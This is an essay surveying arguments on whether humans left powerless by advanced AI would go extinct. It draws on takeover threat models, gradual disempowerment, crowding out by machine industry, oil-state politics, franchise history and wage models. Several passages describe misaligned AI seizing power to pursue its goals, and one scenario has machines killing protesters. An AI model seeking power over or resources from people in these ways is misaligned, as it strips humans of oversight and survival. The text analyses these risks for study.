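# Would humans who lost power to advanced AI survive?

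## What is the argument that powerless humans would die out?

Human disempowerment means that people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. Writers on AI risk use the term for a future in which AI systems, or the few people who own them, do the work, fight the wars and make the decisions, while everybody else lives on without a say. Some think people could live like that indefinitely, perhaps in comfort, while others think a population with no economic value, military strength or political influence would sooner or later disappear. Writers often go from arguing that humans would lose power to arguing that they would die out, and they give this step much less attention than the ones before it.

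Extinction means that no living humans remain. A catastrophe that killed billions but left a few thousand survivors would not be extinction, so the likelihood of many or most people dying has to be estimated separately. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that because people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, an AI that could wreck the world's institutions would still need another way to reach everyone left. They treat extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints that can overlap. A large, healthy and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered if it had lost its influence and had no realistic way to regain it. Long dependence on machines would not be enough to make disempowerment permanent, because people who depend on a system may still be able to change or replace it.

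Extinction is one form of permanent disempowerment, but humans could also permanently lose power and survive. Chimpanzees are alive, for example, but their living conditions depend almost entirely on what humans want. Humans in a similar position might suffer only relative disempowerment, staying well off while their share of influence shrank, or absolute disempowerment, struggling to meet basic needs.

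The dispute is about whether surviving without power could be a stable state for humanity. A stable state persists and returns to itself after a disturbance, so a powerless population that survived three centuries by luck would not be stable. Disempowered humans could in principle regain power or die out, but only extinction is irreversible, which makes it what mathematicians call an absorbing state.

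### Three ways to lose power

Advanced AI could leave most or all people powerless in three ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. In gradual disempowerment, firms, governments and individuals replace people with AI step by step, because the AI does each job better or more cheaply, until people have little influence left. In the third, a small group of people keeps control of the AI and needs nobody else, because machines work and fight for it. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, lists much the same routes, though in his gradual one AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and steer.

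The small-group route differs from the others in that some humans still rule at the end of it. Even if they killed everyone else, humanity would not be extinct unless the rulers later died out too.

Philosophers have given the case for takeover a deductive form, with 2100 as its deadline. It has five steps:

- By 2100 people will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it tried.
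- If they are able to, somebody will, because the commercial and military rewards are large, and because algorithms and cheap computing power spread to more and more builders.
- At least one such system will be misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its designers want.
- A misaligned system of that kind will try to take power, since resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.
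- It will succeed. This follows nearly by definition from calling it capable.

Each step is conditional on the one before, so a reader can assign each a probability and multiply them. Someone who gave 80 per cent to each of the first four steps would get about a 41 per cent chance that all four happen. The total chance that people lose power would be at least that high, because they could also lose it in ways the argument leaves out, such as a group deliberately using AI to take control.

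There are replies to most of the steps. International agreements have restrained nuclear weapons, although those are harder to build than software is to copy, and few people or companies have a stake in developing them. Lessons from aligning weaker systems might carry over to stronger ones. An AI might also have mixed dispositions, some of which would keep it from seizing power, as happens with people. Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only that humans lose control. The further claim that they would die out rests on three brief considerations: the AI could use the resources that people need to live, dead people cannot interfere, and it is hard to think of a reason why an AI that did not rely on human labour would keep people alive. The last consideration relies on a failure to think of such a reason, and most replies to it suggest possible ones.

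### Does powerful AI mean powerless people?

Bales finds a gap earlier in the argument. "Power" can mean the ability to get things done, which he calls power-to, or the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, which he calls power-over. When one party has illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power-to without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do a great deal, and the patients gain abilities as well. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because it helps with nearly any goal, but this is a reason for them to seek power-to. It does not follow directly that humans must lose power, because that conclusion relies on the other meaning, power-over.

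Bales considers two ways the gap might be closed. AI systems might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. He thinks the systems would then have to fall in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to gain from human work or be threatened by human resistance. An AI far beyond that zone would have little reason to control people and might leave them alone. Force would also have to work better than trade, which is doubtful where people could retaliate with the AI systems they still controlled or ally with one powerful system against another.

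The other way humans could die out is that an AI gathers land, energy and materials for its own purposes and leaves people too little, whether or not they pose a threat. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it does require the AI to have goals that are very large in scope and never satisfied. Bales considers whether AI systems will have such goals an open empirical question. He also describes a case in which AI systems take the rest of the galaxy while humans keep most of the Earth's resources, either because the systems have some minimal concern for people or because people hold weapons that would survive a first strike. Humanity would then be relatively disempowered to the most extreme degree, with almost no say in the larger course of civilisation, but nobody would have to die as a result and people could still run a flourishing society on Earth.

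Bales sets extinction aside as a topic, but he notes that many important decisions today rest with people who care whether humanity continues. If those decisions pass to systems without that concern, a safeguard is lost. Overall, he considers the evidence for radical disempowerment speculative and the matter unsettled.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that people would die out after losing power, however they lost it, can be stated in four premises.

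1. Those who hold power protect other people because those people are useful or dangerous to them.
2. Advanced AI makes people neither useful nor dangerous.
3. People still take up land, energy and materials, and they still pose some residual risk to whoever is in charge.
4. Those in power will therefore, sooner or later, remove them or let them perish.

The premise about protection is that rulers or owners keep people alive because they depend on them for work, taxes, military service or compliance. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that even dictators have had to keep their people alive to produce and fight, and have had to worry about rebellion if they went too far. This is plausibly part of the explanation, but the argument needs people's usefulness and the threat of rebellion to be the *only* things that protect them, or at least the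 only ones that would hold up under pressure. If rulers also act out of sympathy, religion, habit or respect for law, some protection remains after the dependence has gone. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on why rulers have in fact looked after people with little power, and on whether law, property or a slight concern for humans could protect people when self-interest does not.

The claim that AI removes both protections is partly a forecast about technology. An AI that could do all office work but could not lay bricks or repair pipes would leave many people useful. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who guesses that an irrecoverable loss of control is one to five years away but that extinction is ten to twenty years away, because robotics is difficult. On that view, people could survive for years after losing control. No ruler has yet had an economy and an army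 without people in them, so there is no direct historical test of the argument. The closest case is probably that of conquered peoples whose labour their conquerors did not want.

The premise about resources and residual risk is in tension with the one before it, because there seems little reason to get rid of people who are no longer dangerous. The ability to do serious damage seems to deter attack, but the ability to do only a little may invite it, because removing the threat is easier than living with it. The argument can still hold, but only if people are too weak to deter attack and still strong enough to be a nuisance, or if the resources they occupy are reason enough on their own. This leaves open when a stronger group would gain by killing a weaker one and, separately, whether people could be crowded out without anyone wanting them dead.

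The argument depends mostly on the words "sooner or later". The earlier premises establish that a reason for protecting people has gone and that some reason for removing them exists, but not that the reason for removing them is strong. Feeding a few billion people might take a tiny fraction of the output of an economy run by advanced AI, so a very weak preference for keeping them alive might be enough. But that preference would have to last. The fate of other species under human rule gives some evidence about how far slight concern goes in practice. It is a separate question whether such concern could last for centuries when people could do nothing if it failed.

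### Killing, crowding out and accumulated risk

People who make this argument often have different events in mind. In one version, someone decides to kill people. In another, no one decides to, but people can no longer get what they need to live. In a third, a small chance of disaster each year adds up over time. Proof that killing never benefits the killer would not show that people could afford food.

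One version of the argument is that the people who control the machines might deliberately kill everyone else. Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage making this argument in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. It describes a world in which machines do everything better than people and a tiny elite controls the large systems of machines. Human work is no longer necessary, so the masses become "superfluous, a useless burden on the system", and a ruthless elite may simply exterminate them. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but still thought the reasoning in the passage had some merit and needed an answer.

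Kaczynski's passage about a useless burden describes more than one outcome. A humane elite, he wrote, might use propaganda or other techniques to lower the birth rate until the mass of humanity died out. A soft-hearted one might look after everybody's physical needs and keep them busy with hobbies, and people would live on, perhaps happily, with the status of domestic animals. So this early statement of the idea already included survival without power as a possible outcome, depending on the character of the elite. Kaczynski also considered the case in which people drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide, but he declined to guess what the machines would do then.

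A decade later, Frase (2011) gave the deliberate version a name and a more political mechanism. In *Four Futures*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, he imagined four societies in which automation had ended the need for labour, sorted by whether resources were abundant or scarce and whether society was equal or hierarchical. He called the scarce, hierarchical one "exterminism", a word he took from the historian E. P. Thompson. In Frase's account, workers and capitalists used to have opposed interests but needed each other. Once robots do the work, capitalists no longer need workers, but their interests are still opposed. The rich could buy off the poor with welfare, but the poor would keep demanding more and the rich would again fear expropriation. The rich could instead retreat behind walls and drones, but the walls might one day fail. Frase considers both arrangements unstable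 and thinks they could lead to a war of extermination against the poor.

Frase's argument depends on the poor remaining a threat. In a later book, quoted in a review by Szetela, he describes "a world where the poor are merely a danger and an inconvenience". People who had lost all power would be only an inconvenience, so there would be much less pressure to kill them. The instability he describes could also end with the poor taking the wealth. His argument also depends heavily on scarcity. When he keeps the hierarchy but makes resources abundant, he gets a society that lives off licence fees and still needs people as consumers. He offered the four societies as simplified types and did not claim that exterminism was the likely one.

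Machines could crowd humans out without being hostile to them. Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which disappeared after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what humans could afford, until biological humans were "squeezed out of existence". He added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax robot industries to support people in high style, perhaps for a long while. Human survival would then depend on whether governments kept doing this for people who could no longer make them do it.

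Mowshowitz, discussing a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, expects humans to be crowded out even if every AI system faithfully follows its instructions, because those who hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those who don't, and humans will lose control of resources as a by-product. He thinks they would be unlikely to survive this for long. Deliberate killing and crowding out would probably happen at different stages of AI development. Killing people to stop them interfering makes sense only while they can still interfere, but crowding out can continue after they have no influence left.

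The version about accumulated risk assumes only a hazard, the chance per year that something destroys the surviving population. It requires neither malice nor scarcity. The cause might be a war between rival AI systems, an industrial accident, or a change in the goals of whoever is in charge. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At one in a thousand per year, humans would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a millennium, and over a long enough time the chance of survival approaches zero. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish avoiding extinction for a fixed period from avoiding it for good, so a claim that humans would survive means little unless it specifies a period.

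A constant risk of extinction would eventually wipe out any population, including humans who kept all their power. To show that powerlessness causes extinction, the argument has to show that it raises this risk or stops it from falling. One plausible reason it would is that people without power cannot repair their own defences after a near miss.

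## Why have rulers looked after people with little power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that rulers have protected people because they needed them. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well because neither could run without them. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But a government that needs skilled workers will also build schools even if nobody votes for them. The paper argues that this second kind of influence may matter more, though people easily overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

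### What rulers need people for

The economy needs people as workers and customers. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has been about 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Most people can buy things because they earn wages. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved on to more complex ones. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them few other tasks to move to, and a strike would achieve little if the employer had a cheaper replacement ready. People might still live on income from shares or state payments, but whoever paid them would need nothing from them.

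A government that relies on taxing its citizens has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to pay, particularly since tax collection works only if most people comply without force. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of authoritarian governments that had to invest in education and the rule of law, and whose countries became democracies within about two generations. If AI companies produced most of the revenue, a government would have more reason to look after the companies than the citizens.

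Rulers also need soldiers, police and officials. Even a dictator depends on people who may refuse an order or stand aside while somebody else overthrows him, so he has to avoid angering the parts of the population they come from. Judges and clerks have a milder kind of discretion because they decide how to apply the rules. Autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. AI that drafted laws and decided cases could similarly remove officials' discretion, and might make the law too complicated for ordinary people to use.

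Rulers have also looked after people with little power because those people might revolt. The threat of revolt may protect people for longer than the other reasons do, since software could replace tax accountants well before robots could hold a city against a crowd. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on them. A government with good enough surveillance might only have to arrest a few organisers to prevent a revolt.

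Even without AI, rulers' dependence on people has not reliably protected those people. In 1932 and 1933 the Soviet government needed its peasants to grow grain, but took so much of it that millions of them starved. The Chinese government's policies caused an even deadlier famine between 1959 and 1961. Kulveit and colleagues write that systems reliant on people have eventually collapsed when they failed to support basic human needs. But rulers who need people in general can apparently stay in power after a great many of them die. The Soviet Union lasted almost six more decades after its famine, and the Chinese Communist Party is still in power.

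### Can one institution make up for another?

The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI and paying everybody an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this would shift the burden from one system to another. People who once had some influence over the government as taxpayers would depend on it for their living. That would give the government power over them at a time when it had less need of their work and loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem with other remedies. A state that protected people from harmful AI-made culture would gain power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct control over the state would leave it more exposed to any influence AI had on their opinions.

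This is a good objection to treating redistribution as a complete answer, but living on state payments does not by itself make people powerless. Pensioners in rich democracies live on them, and politicians court them because they vote. A universal income would become dangerous if elections stopped deciding who governs, so the objection is strongest if elections would not survive once rulers stopped depending on people in other ways.

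Kulveit and colleagues also assume that societal systems are now "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want. A critic objected in 2026 that they offer little support for this, and that in a footnote they claim only "some degree of alignment". The critic cited a rise in the share of American adults with the lowest levels of reading skill, from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, and a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that a majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If the critic is right, AI would arrive in societies that have already lost some of their ability to notice and correct a decline.

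This criticism makes the loss of influence look closer, but it is partly reassuring about survival. If most Americans had so little independent influence over policy, something else was keeping them fed and housed. It may have been their usefulness, or richer people may have wanted many of the same policies. Losing influence therefore seems less likely to mean losing everything else.

### States that live on oil

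Oil states are the closest thing to a test of what governments do when they need their people less. They live on resource rents, the income from owning something scarce, such as oil or land, beyond the cost of producing it. Pumping oil takes few workers, and a government with enough oil hardly has to tax anyone. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and many believe oil wealth harms these countries' politics, an idea known as the political resource curse.

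*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) prompted much of the statistical work. Ross scored 113 states from 0 to 10 for how democratic they were between 1971 and 1997. He then tested whether the size of a state's fuel exports relative to its economy predicted its score five years later, controlling for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and how democratic the state was initially. An increase of one standard deviation in oil reliance was associated with a score 0.49 points lower. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola in 1995, the predicted loss was 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. That fits the dependence claim, because farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

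Ross also tested how oil might make states less democratic. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and the effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent when he took this into account. Government spending accounted for about 7 per cent of the oil effect and military spending for about 6 per cent, although the evidence on military spending was weak. The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he used tax figures from two or three years earlier. The results therefore give some support to the tax explanation, but most of the oil effect remained after each test, and something other than rulers' reduced dependence on their people may explain it.

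Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, doubted that oil and minerals make countries less democratic. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and the Saudi monarchy might have been just as autocratic without it. They therefore compared countries with their own past, using data that went back to 1800, to see whether a country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests greater reliance went with slightly more democracy. Ross had already reported in a footnote to his article that oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself.

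Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data using the same models. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the oil rents. Governments in developing countries then took over this income, and Andersen and Ross find that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Splitting the data by period gives researchers an extra chance to find an effect, but there is a good reason for this split, since oil can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government receives the income.

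Probably the best evidence that governments give people more say when they need their people again comes from countries where the oil began to run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries past their peak in oil production. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries without oil were becoming more democratic too, so the comparison with the general trend matters more. After 15 years, the countries past their peak had gained an average of 9 percentage points relative to that trend, and the larger producers had gained about 20.

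Researchers still disagree about the resource curse as a whole. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* (Brooks and Kurtz) suggests that the field is perhaps further from consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. There is more agreement that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, a finding Ross (2015) calls robust in a literature review. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) also reports substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule, but no consensus that a general curse exists. Democracies have often coped with oil wealth. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) points out that oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that Guyana's recent and enormous discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics so far.

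### Norway and the Gulf

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. In 1995 its fuel exports equalled about 13 per cent of GDP, and its democracy showed no sign of damage. One explanation is that Norway had elections, courts and a competent civil service long before it had oil. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) offer some indirect support for this. They studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found evidence of a curse when they did not control for earlier institutions that promote democracy. Another explanation is that Norway was already rich. In Ross's model, an oil field producing 10 billion dollars a year lowers the democracy score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if income is 800 dollars a head, but by only 0.16 points if it is 8,000.

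The Norwegian government never stopped needing Norwegians, who still do most of the country's work, pay high taxes and serve in its army. Norway's record suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but it is little evidence of whether they would survive if the state no longer needed anybody.

Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and provide public jobs, health care and subsidised housing, while giving them little say in government. Citizens get these benefits even though foreigners do most of the private sector's work, so usefulness does not decide how well people live there. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten of Qatar's residents, and the economy would stop without them. Yet they cannot vote, their right to stay has usually depended on an employer, and many have lived in crowded camps and worked in dangerous heat.

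Part of the explanation is that workers who are useful as a group gain little from it if their employer can easily replace any one of them. The citizens also have advantages unrelated to work. They share a religion, a history and often family ties with their rulers, and they could support a revolt or a rival prince. Fear clearly plays some part. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about 130 billion dollars of extra spending. It is hard to tell how much of the generosity would remain if rulers had nothing to fear. Oil governments elsewhere have been much less generous. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but most of its people stayed poor.

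Oil states therefore suggest that people tend to have less influence when their government doesn't need them, but that their standard of living can be very high or very low depending on who rules them. Oil states are an incomplete test, because even the richest oil monarchy has needed human soldiers, police and officials. Whether income from natural resources makes mass killing more likely is a separate question.

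### Why elites shared the vote

If dependence protects people, one would expect elites to have granted political rights when they most needed or feared the people asking for them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their model, a rich elite governs, and occasional crises give the poor a real chance of overthrowing it. The elite could offer to tax itself and share the money, but both sides know it could stop paying once the crisis passes. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once it is stronger. Giving the poor the vote solves it, because they can then set taxes themselves even when there is no crisis.

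In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if the poor can threaten revolution nearly all the time, the elite doesn't need to give them the vote, because the constant threat makes its promise to keep paying them believable. They use this to explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, developed social insurance before full democracy. A population that could never threaten revolution would get neither the vote nor the money. The model is less useful for people who already have the vote, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can't take it back. That was a reasonable simplification for nineteenth-century Britain, but it would be a large assumption about a government with an automated army.

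The other common explanation is that rulers needed soldiers. Swedish campaigners before the First World War demanded "one man, one vote, one gun", and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam. But many rulers relied on soldiers without giving them an equal vote. Prussia had conscription from 1814 and until 1918 kept an electoral system that gave more weight to the votes of richer taxpayers. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South could not vote until 1965. Military need gave people an argument and some bargaining power, but they often had to press their case for decades before they succeeded.

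Military need and fear of revolt explain women's suffrage less well. Swiss men voted in 1971 to let women vote in national elections, although the army did not draft women and nobody expected them to overthrow the government. It seems more likely that men, including husbands and sons, changed their minds about what was fair. Rights have also outlasted the need that helped to create them. The United States kept the voting age at 18 after it ended the draft in 1973. This is modest evidence that people would not lose their rights as soon as they stopped being useful, although the American government still needed those young people to work and pay taxes.

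### People who cannot work

Pensioners and severely disabled people are a closer comparison to humans who lost power to AI, because many of them produce little that employers or governments want, and their care is expensive. Rich countries support them anyway. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people have selfish reasons to back pensions, since they expect to grow old and would otherwise have to support their own parents. People with severe intellectual disabilities rarely have much political influence of their own, so they rely more on relatives, carers and the widespread feeling that abandoning them would be wrong.

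English history suggests that this support did not depend on the vote. From 1601 the law required each parish to tax its better-off residents to maintain people who were too old, ill or disabled to work. Few of those people could vote, and well into the twentieth century accepting poor relief disqualified a man who otherwise could. Parishes still supported them for three centuries. Fear of disorder was part of the reason, but it can hardly explain payments to the blind and the bedridden, and religious duty and local custom probably mattered more. The support was often miserable, though most parishes did not leave people to starve. After 1834 the authorities deliberately made life in the workhouse worse than the life of the poorest labourer outside it.

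Nazi Germany killed disabled and mentally ill people, and said openly that they cost too much. Propaganda posters put the lifetime cost to the community of a person with a hereditary illness at 60,000 Reichsmarks, and school textbooks included arithmetic problems about the expense of asylums. When the killing programme began in 1939, officials sent institutions a form that asked what work each patient could do, and the doctors who chose the victims gave great weight to the answers. By the programme's own count, its staff gassed 70,273 people between January 1940 and August 1941. An official then calculated that these deaths would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years. Historians estimate that the whole programme, including later killings by starvation and drugs, killed 250,000 people, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

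Cost doesn't fully explain the killings, because other countries with asylums and tight budgets did not murder their patients. The Nazis also believed that disabled people were damaging the German race, and the war helped them hide the killings and gave them a use for the hospital beds. But among the people this ideology targeted, the ability to work often decided who lived. The victims' relatives also made some difference. Families and clergy protested, most famously Bishop Clemens von Galen in a sermon of August 1941, and Hitler stopped the gassings later that month. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to his decision, and staff went on killing patients more quietly, but even a wartime dictatorship had some reason to care what the victims' families thought.

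On this evidence, people who stop being useful can expect to lose influence, especially where they had little to begin with. Their standard of living depends much more on who is in charge, and rulers have seldom killed people *only* because they were useless. That counts against the idea that only usefulness and fear have ever protected anyone. But nearly all of these people had someone to speak for them whom the rulers still needed, such as a daughter who could vote, a cousin in the army or a bishop with a large congregation. If AI made everyone outside the ruling group powerless at the same time, those advocates would be powerless too, and any remaining protection would have to come from the rulers themselves.

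## Could people be crowded out without anyone wanting them dead?

People could die out even if no ruler, company or AI system decided to kill them. Machines and humans both need land, energy and materials, but humans also need clean air, fresh water, mild temperatures and food. Rapid growth in machine production could deprive people of what they need as a side effect. It might make the Earth uninhabitable, or leave it habitable but make land and food too expensive for people to buy.

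### Changing the planet

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call the physical version of this the Human Fragility Argument. It concerns what they call prepotent AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and which nobody could stop even if every human agreed to try. Such AI would not have to be more intelligent than people in every way. A virus can destroy a much larger organism just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. The argument goes like this:

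1. Human bodies survive only in a narrow range of conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, the right pressure and temperature, low radiation and complicated kinds of food.
2. Machines can work in a much wider range of conditions, including under the sea, in space and on Mars.
3. Prepotent AI would change the whole Earth, and people could not reverse the changes.
4. Changes that build up for long enough will probably push at least one condition outside the range humans can bear.
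5. So unless somebody makes an effort to prevent it, prepotent AI will probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

Critch and Krueger accept that any particular route to disaster is unlikely, so their argument depends on there being many. If humans needed twenty conditions to survive, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 64 per cent. But the failures are probably not independent. Whoever preserved the oxygen would probably preserve the water too, and if all twenty conditions held or failed together, the total risk would be 5 per cent.

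Waste heat is a simple example of how growth alone could cross a limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machine industry started from today's level of energy use, grew by 20 per cent a year and ran on nuclear power, its waste heat would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in about 22 years. That would have roughly the same warming effect as human activity so far. About 13 years later, the waste heat would be ten times as large. Owners who cared about people could slow down or move the industry into space, but others would have little reason to stop until the heat damaged the machines.

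Critch and Krueger compare an "arbitrarily generated" AI system of this kind to an arbitrarily generated planet, where humans would almost certainly not survive. They are right about planets, since astronomers have confirmed more than 6,000 outside the solar system and don't know of one where a person could live unprotected. But developers train and test AI systems rather than picking them at random, and they usually want to sell them to people. An AI system would also start on a planet that is already habitable, so it would have to change the planet a great deal before everyone died.

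Critch and Krueger largely accept this point. They write that the risk depends on how much effort people put into making AI safe, but they leave open how much would be enough. Some research on industrial accidents suggests that complex systems with tightly connected parts will eventually fail badly, while other research describes organisations that have run dangerous systems for decades without a serious accident. The planet comparison is therefore most useful as a warning about AI that nobody has designed with human survival in mind. Companies can make products that people want without designing for survival, as oil companies did for more than a century while changing the atmosphere.

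### Losing the means to pay

People might reach this point through ordinary business. In another of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, companies run entirely by AI start in fields such as finance and logistics, then move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. Once these companies can meet all their needs by trading with each other, they no longer need humans. Most people then have no power "to bid for the continued preservation of the human species". No single developer would have planned this, so nobody would be responsible for making the combined result safe. People would survive only if the leading companies agreed, for reasons unrelated to what people produced, to support them and limit pollution.

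High prices could harm people before pollution did, as in Moravec's free market of robotic industries. A field can grow wheat or hold solar panels. If a data centre will pay more for the electricity than people will pay for the bread, a landowner who wants the most money will choose the panels. Kulveit and colleagues warn that necessities could become unaffordable in this way even as total output grew, and that an economy built around AI might also stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people depend on.

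Similar things have happened among humans. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted their tenants because sheep farming paid better. Most of those tenants survived because they could find work or land somewhere else. In Bengal in 1943, wartime spending helped drive up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers, and about two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had nearly as much food that year as usual, and that the labourers starved because they could not afford it. Other scholars think the harvest was worse than he believed, but prices clearly affected who went hungry.

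Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine an extreme version in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Robots gain legal rights, take over almost all work from about 2030, and become most of the world's consumers and voters. In one region after another, using farmland for solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops. Machines kill violent protesters as pests, and most other people starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility people can avoid, not a prediction.

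They use "omnicide" to mean the death of all or almost all humans, so their scenario does not necessarily end in extinction. Higher prices would first hurt people who had to buy or rent what they needed. A small community that farmed its own land could survive as long as it kept the land and the air and water stayed clean. Higher prices alone therefore seem more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone. Changes to the atmosphere or climate would also affect the remaining farmers.

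### What would people earn?

Whether most people could afford food would depend largely on wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks that machines take over in order of difficulty. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all of them. If there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be, and enough hard ones remain, workers stay scarce and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, and wages collapse to what the machine earns. In the paper's simulations of full automation within five or twenty years, output grows about ten times faster than it would otherwise, but wages collapse.

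The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs something that nobody can make more of. Korinek and Suh use minerals as their example, and land would work in much the same way. In this version of the model, wages eventually fall to the return on machines even if there are always some tasks that only people can do. In one simulation, where the owners of minerals receive 10 per cent of output, wages peak after about ten years and labour is no longer scarce after about 25.

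Their equations also give the rent on a unit of the scarce resource compared with a worker's wage. Once machines and workers are interchangeable, the ratio is

rent ÷ wage = ((1 − *α*) ÷ *α*) × (*K* + *L*) ÷ *M*

Here *K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of workers, *M* the amount of the resource, and 1 − *α* the share of output that the resource's owners receive. Because *M* is fixed, doubling the combined number of machines and workers doubles the rent relative to the wage. A person who lives on wages and has to rent land can therefore afford less of it as the machines multiply, even if the wage stays the same.

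In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages, though not about how much anyone would need workers. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which does not. As computing power becomes abundant, AI comes to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. People can still earn something because computing power has other uses. If an AI system needed five dollars' worth of computing power to do an hour of somebody's work, an employer might pay a person up to five dollars to do it instead.

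That ceiling stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then provide almost none of the world's computing power.

Restrepo finds that total wages would still be at least as high as they were before AGI. Workers could in principle move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. In an efficient economy, moving could not increase total output, so they must already be contributing at least that much where they are, and competition means they are paid for it. But total wages can rise while many people's wages fall. The argument also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would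 need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that it would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise in his model. That would benefit people who own some of those resources, but it doesn't guarantee anything to a person who owns none. His examples of bottleneck work include feeding and sheltering people. That makes sense in an economy that exists to serve people, but one that mostly served machines could keep growing without it.

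### Can people trade and still go hungry?

Economists often reply to fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can complete 100 designs or 20 repairs in a day, and a person can complete one design or one repair. The machine's owner gives up five designs for each repair the machine does, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person does repairs and trades them for between one and five designs each.

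Restrepo points out that when one side of a trade is large enough to do both kinds of work, its own costs set the price. An AI economy would therefore pay about five designs for a repair, and the person would get nearly all the gains from this trade. But suppose that growing a day's food takes land for which an AI company would pay ten designs a day. The person earns five and cannot buy the food. They are still better off than they would be without trade, when they could produce only one design. The principle guarantees this gain, but not that it is big enough to live on.

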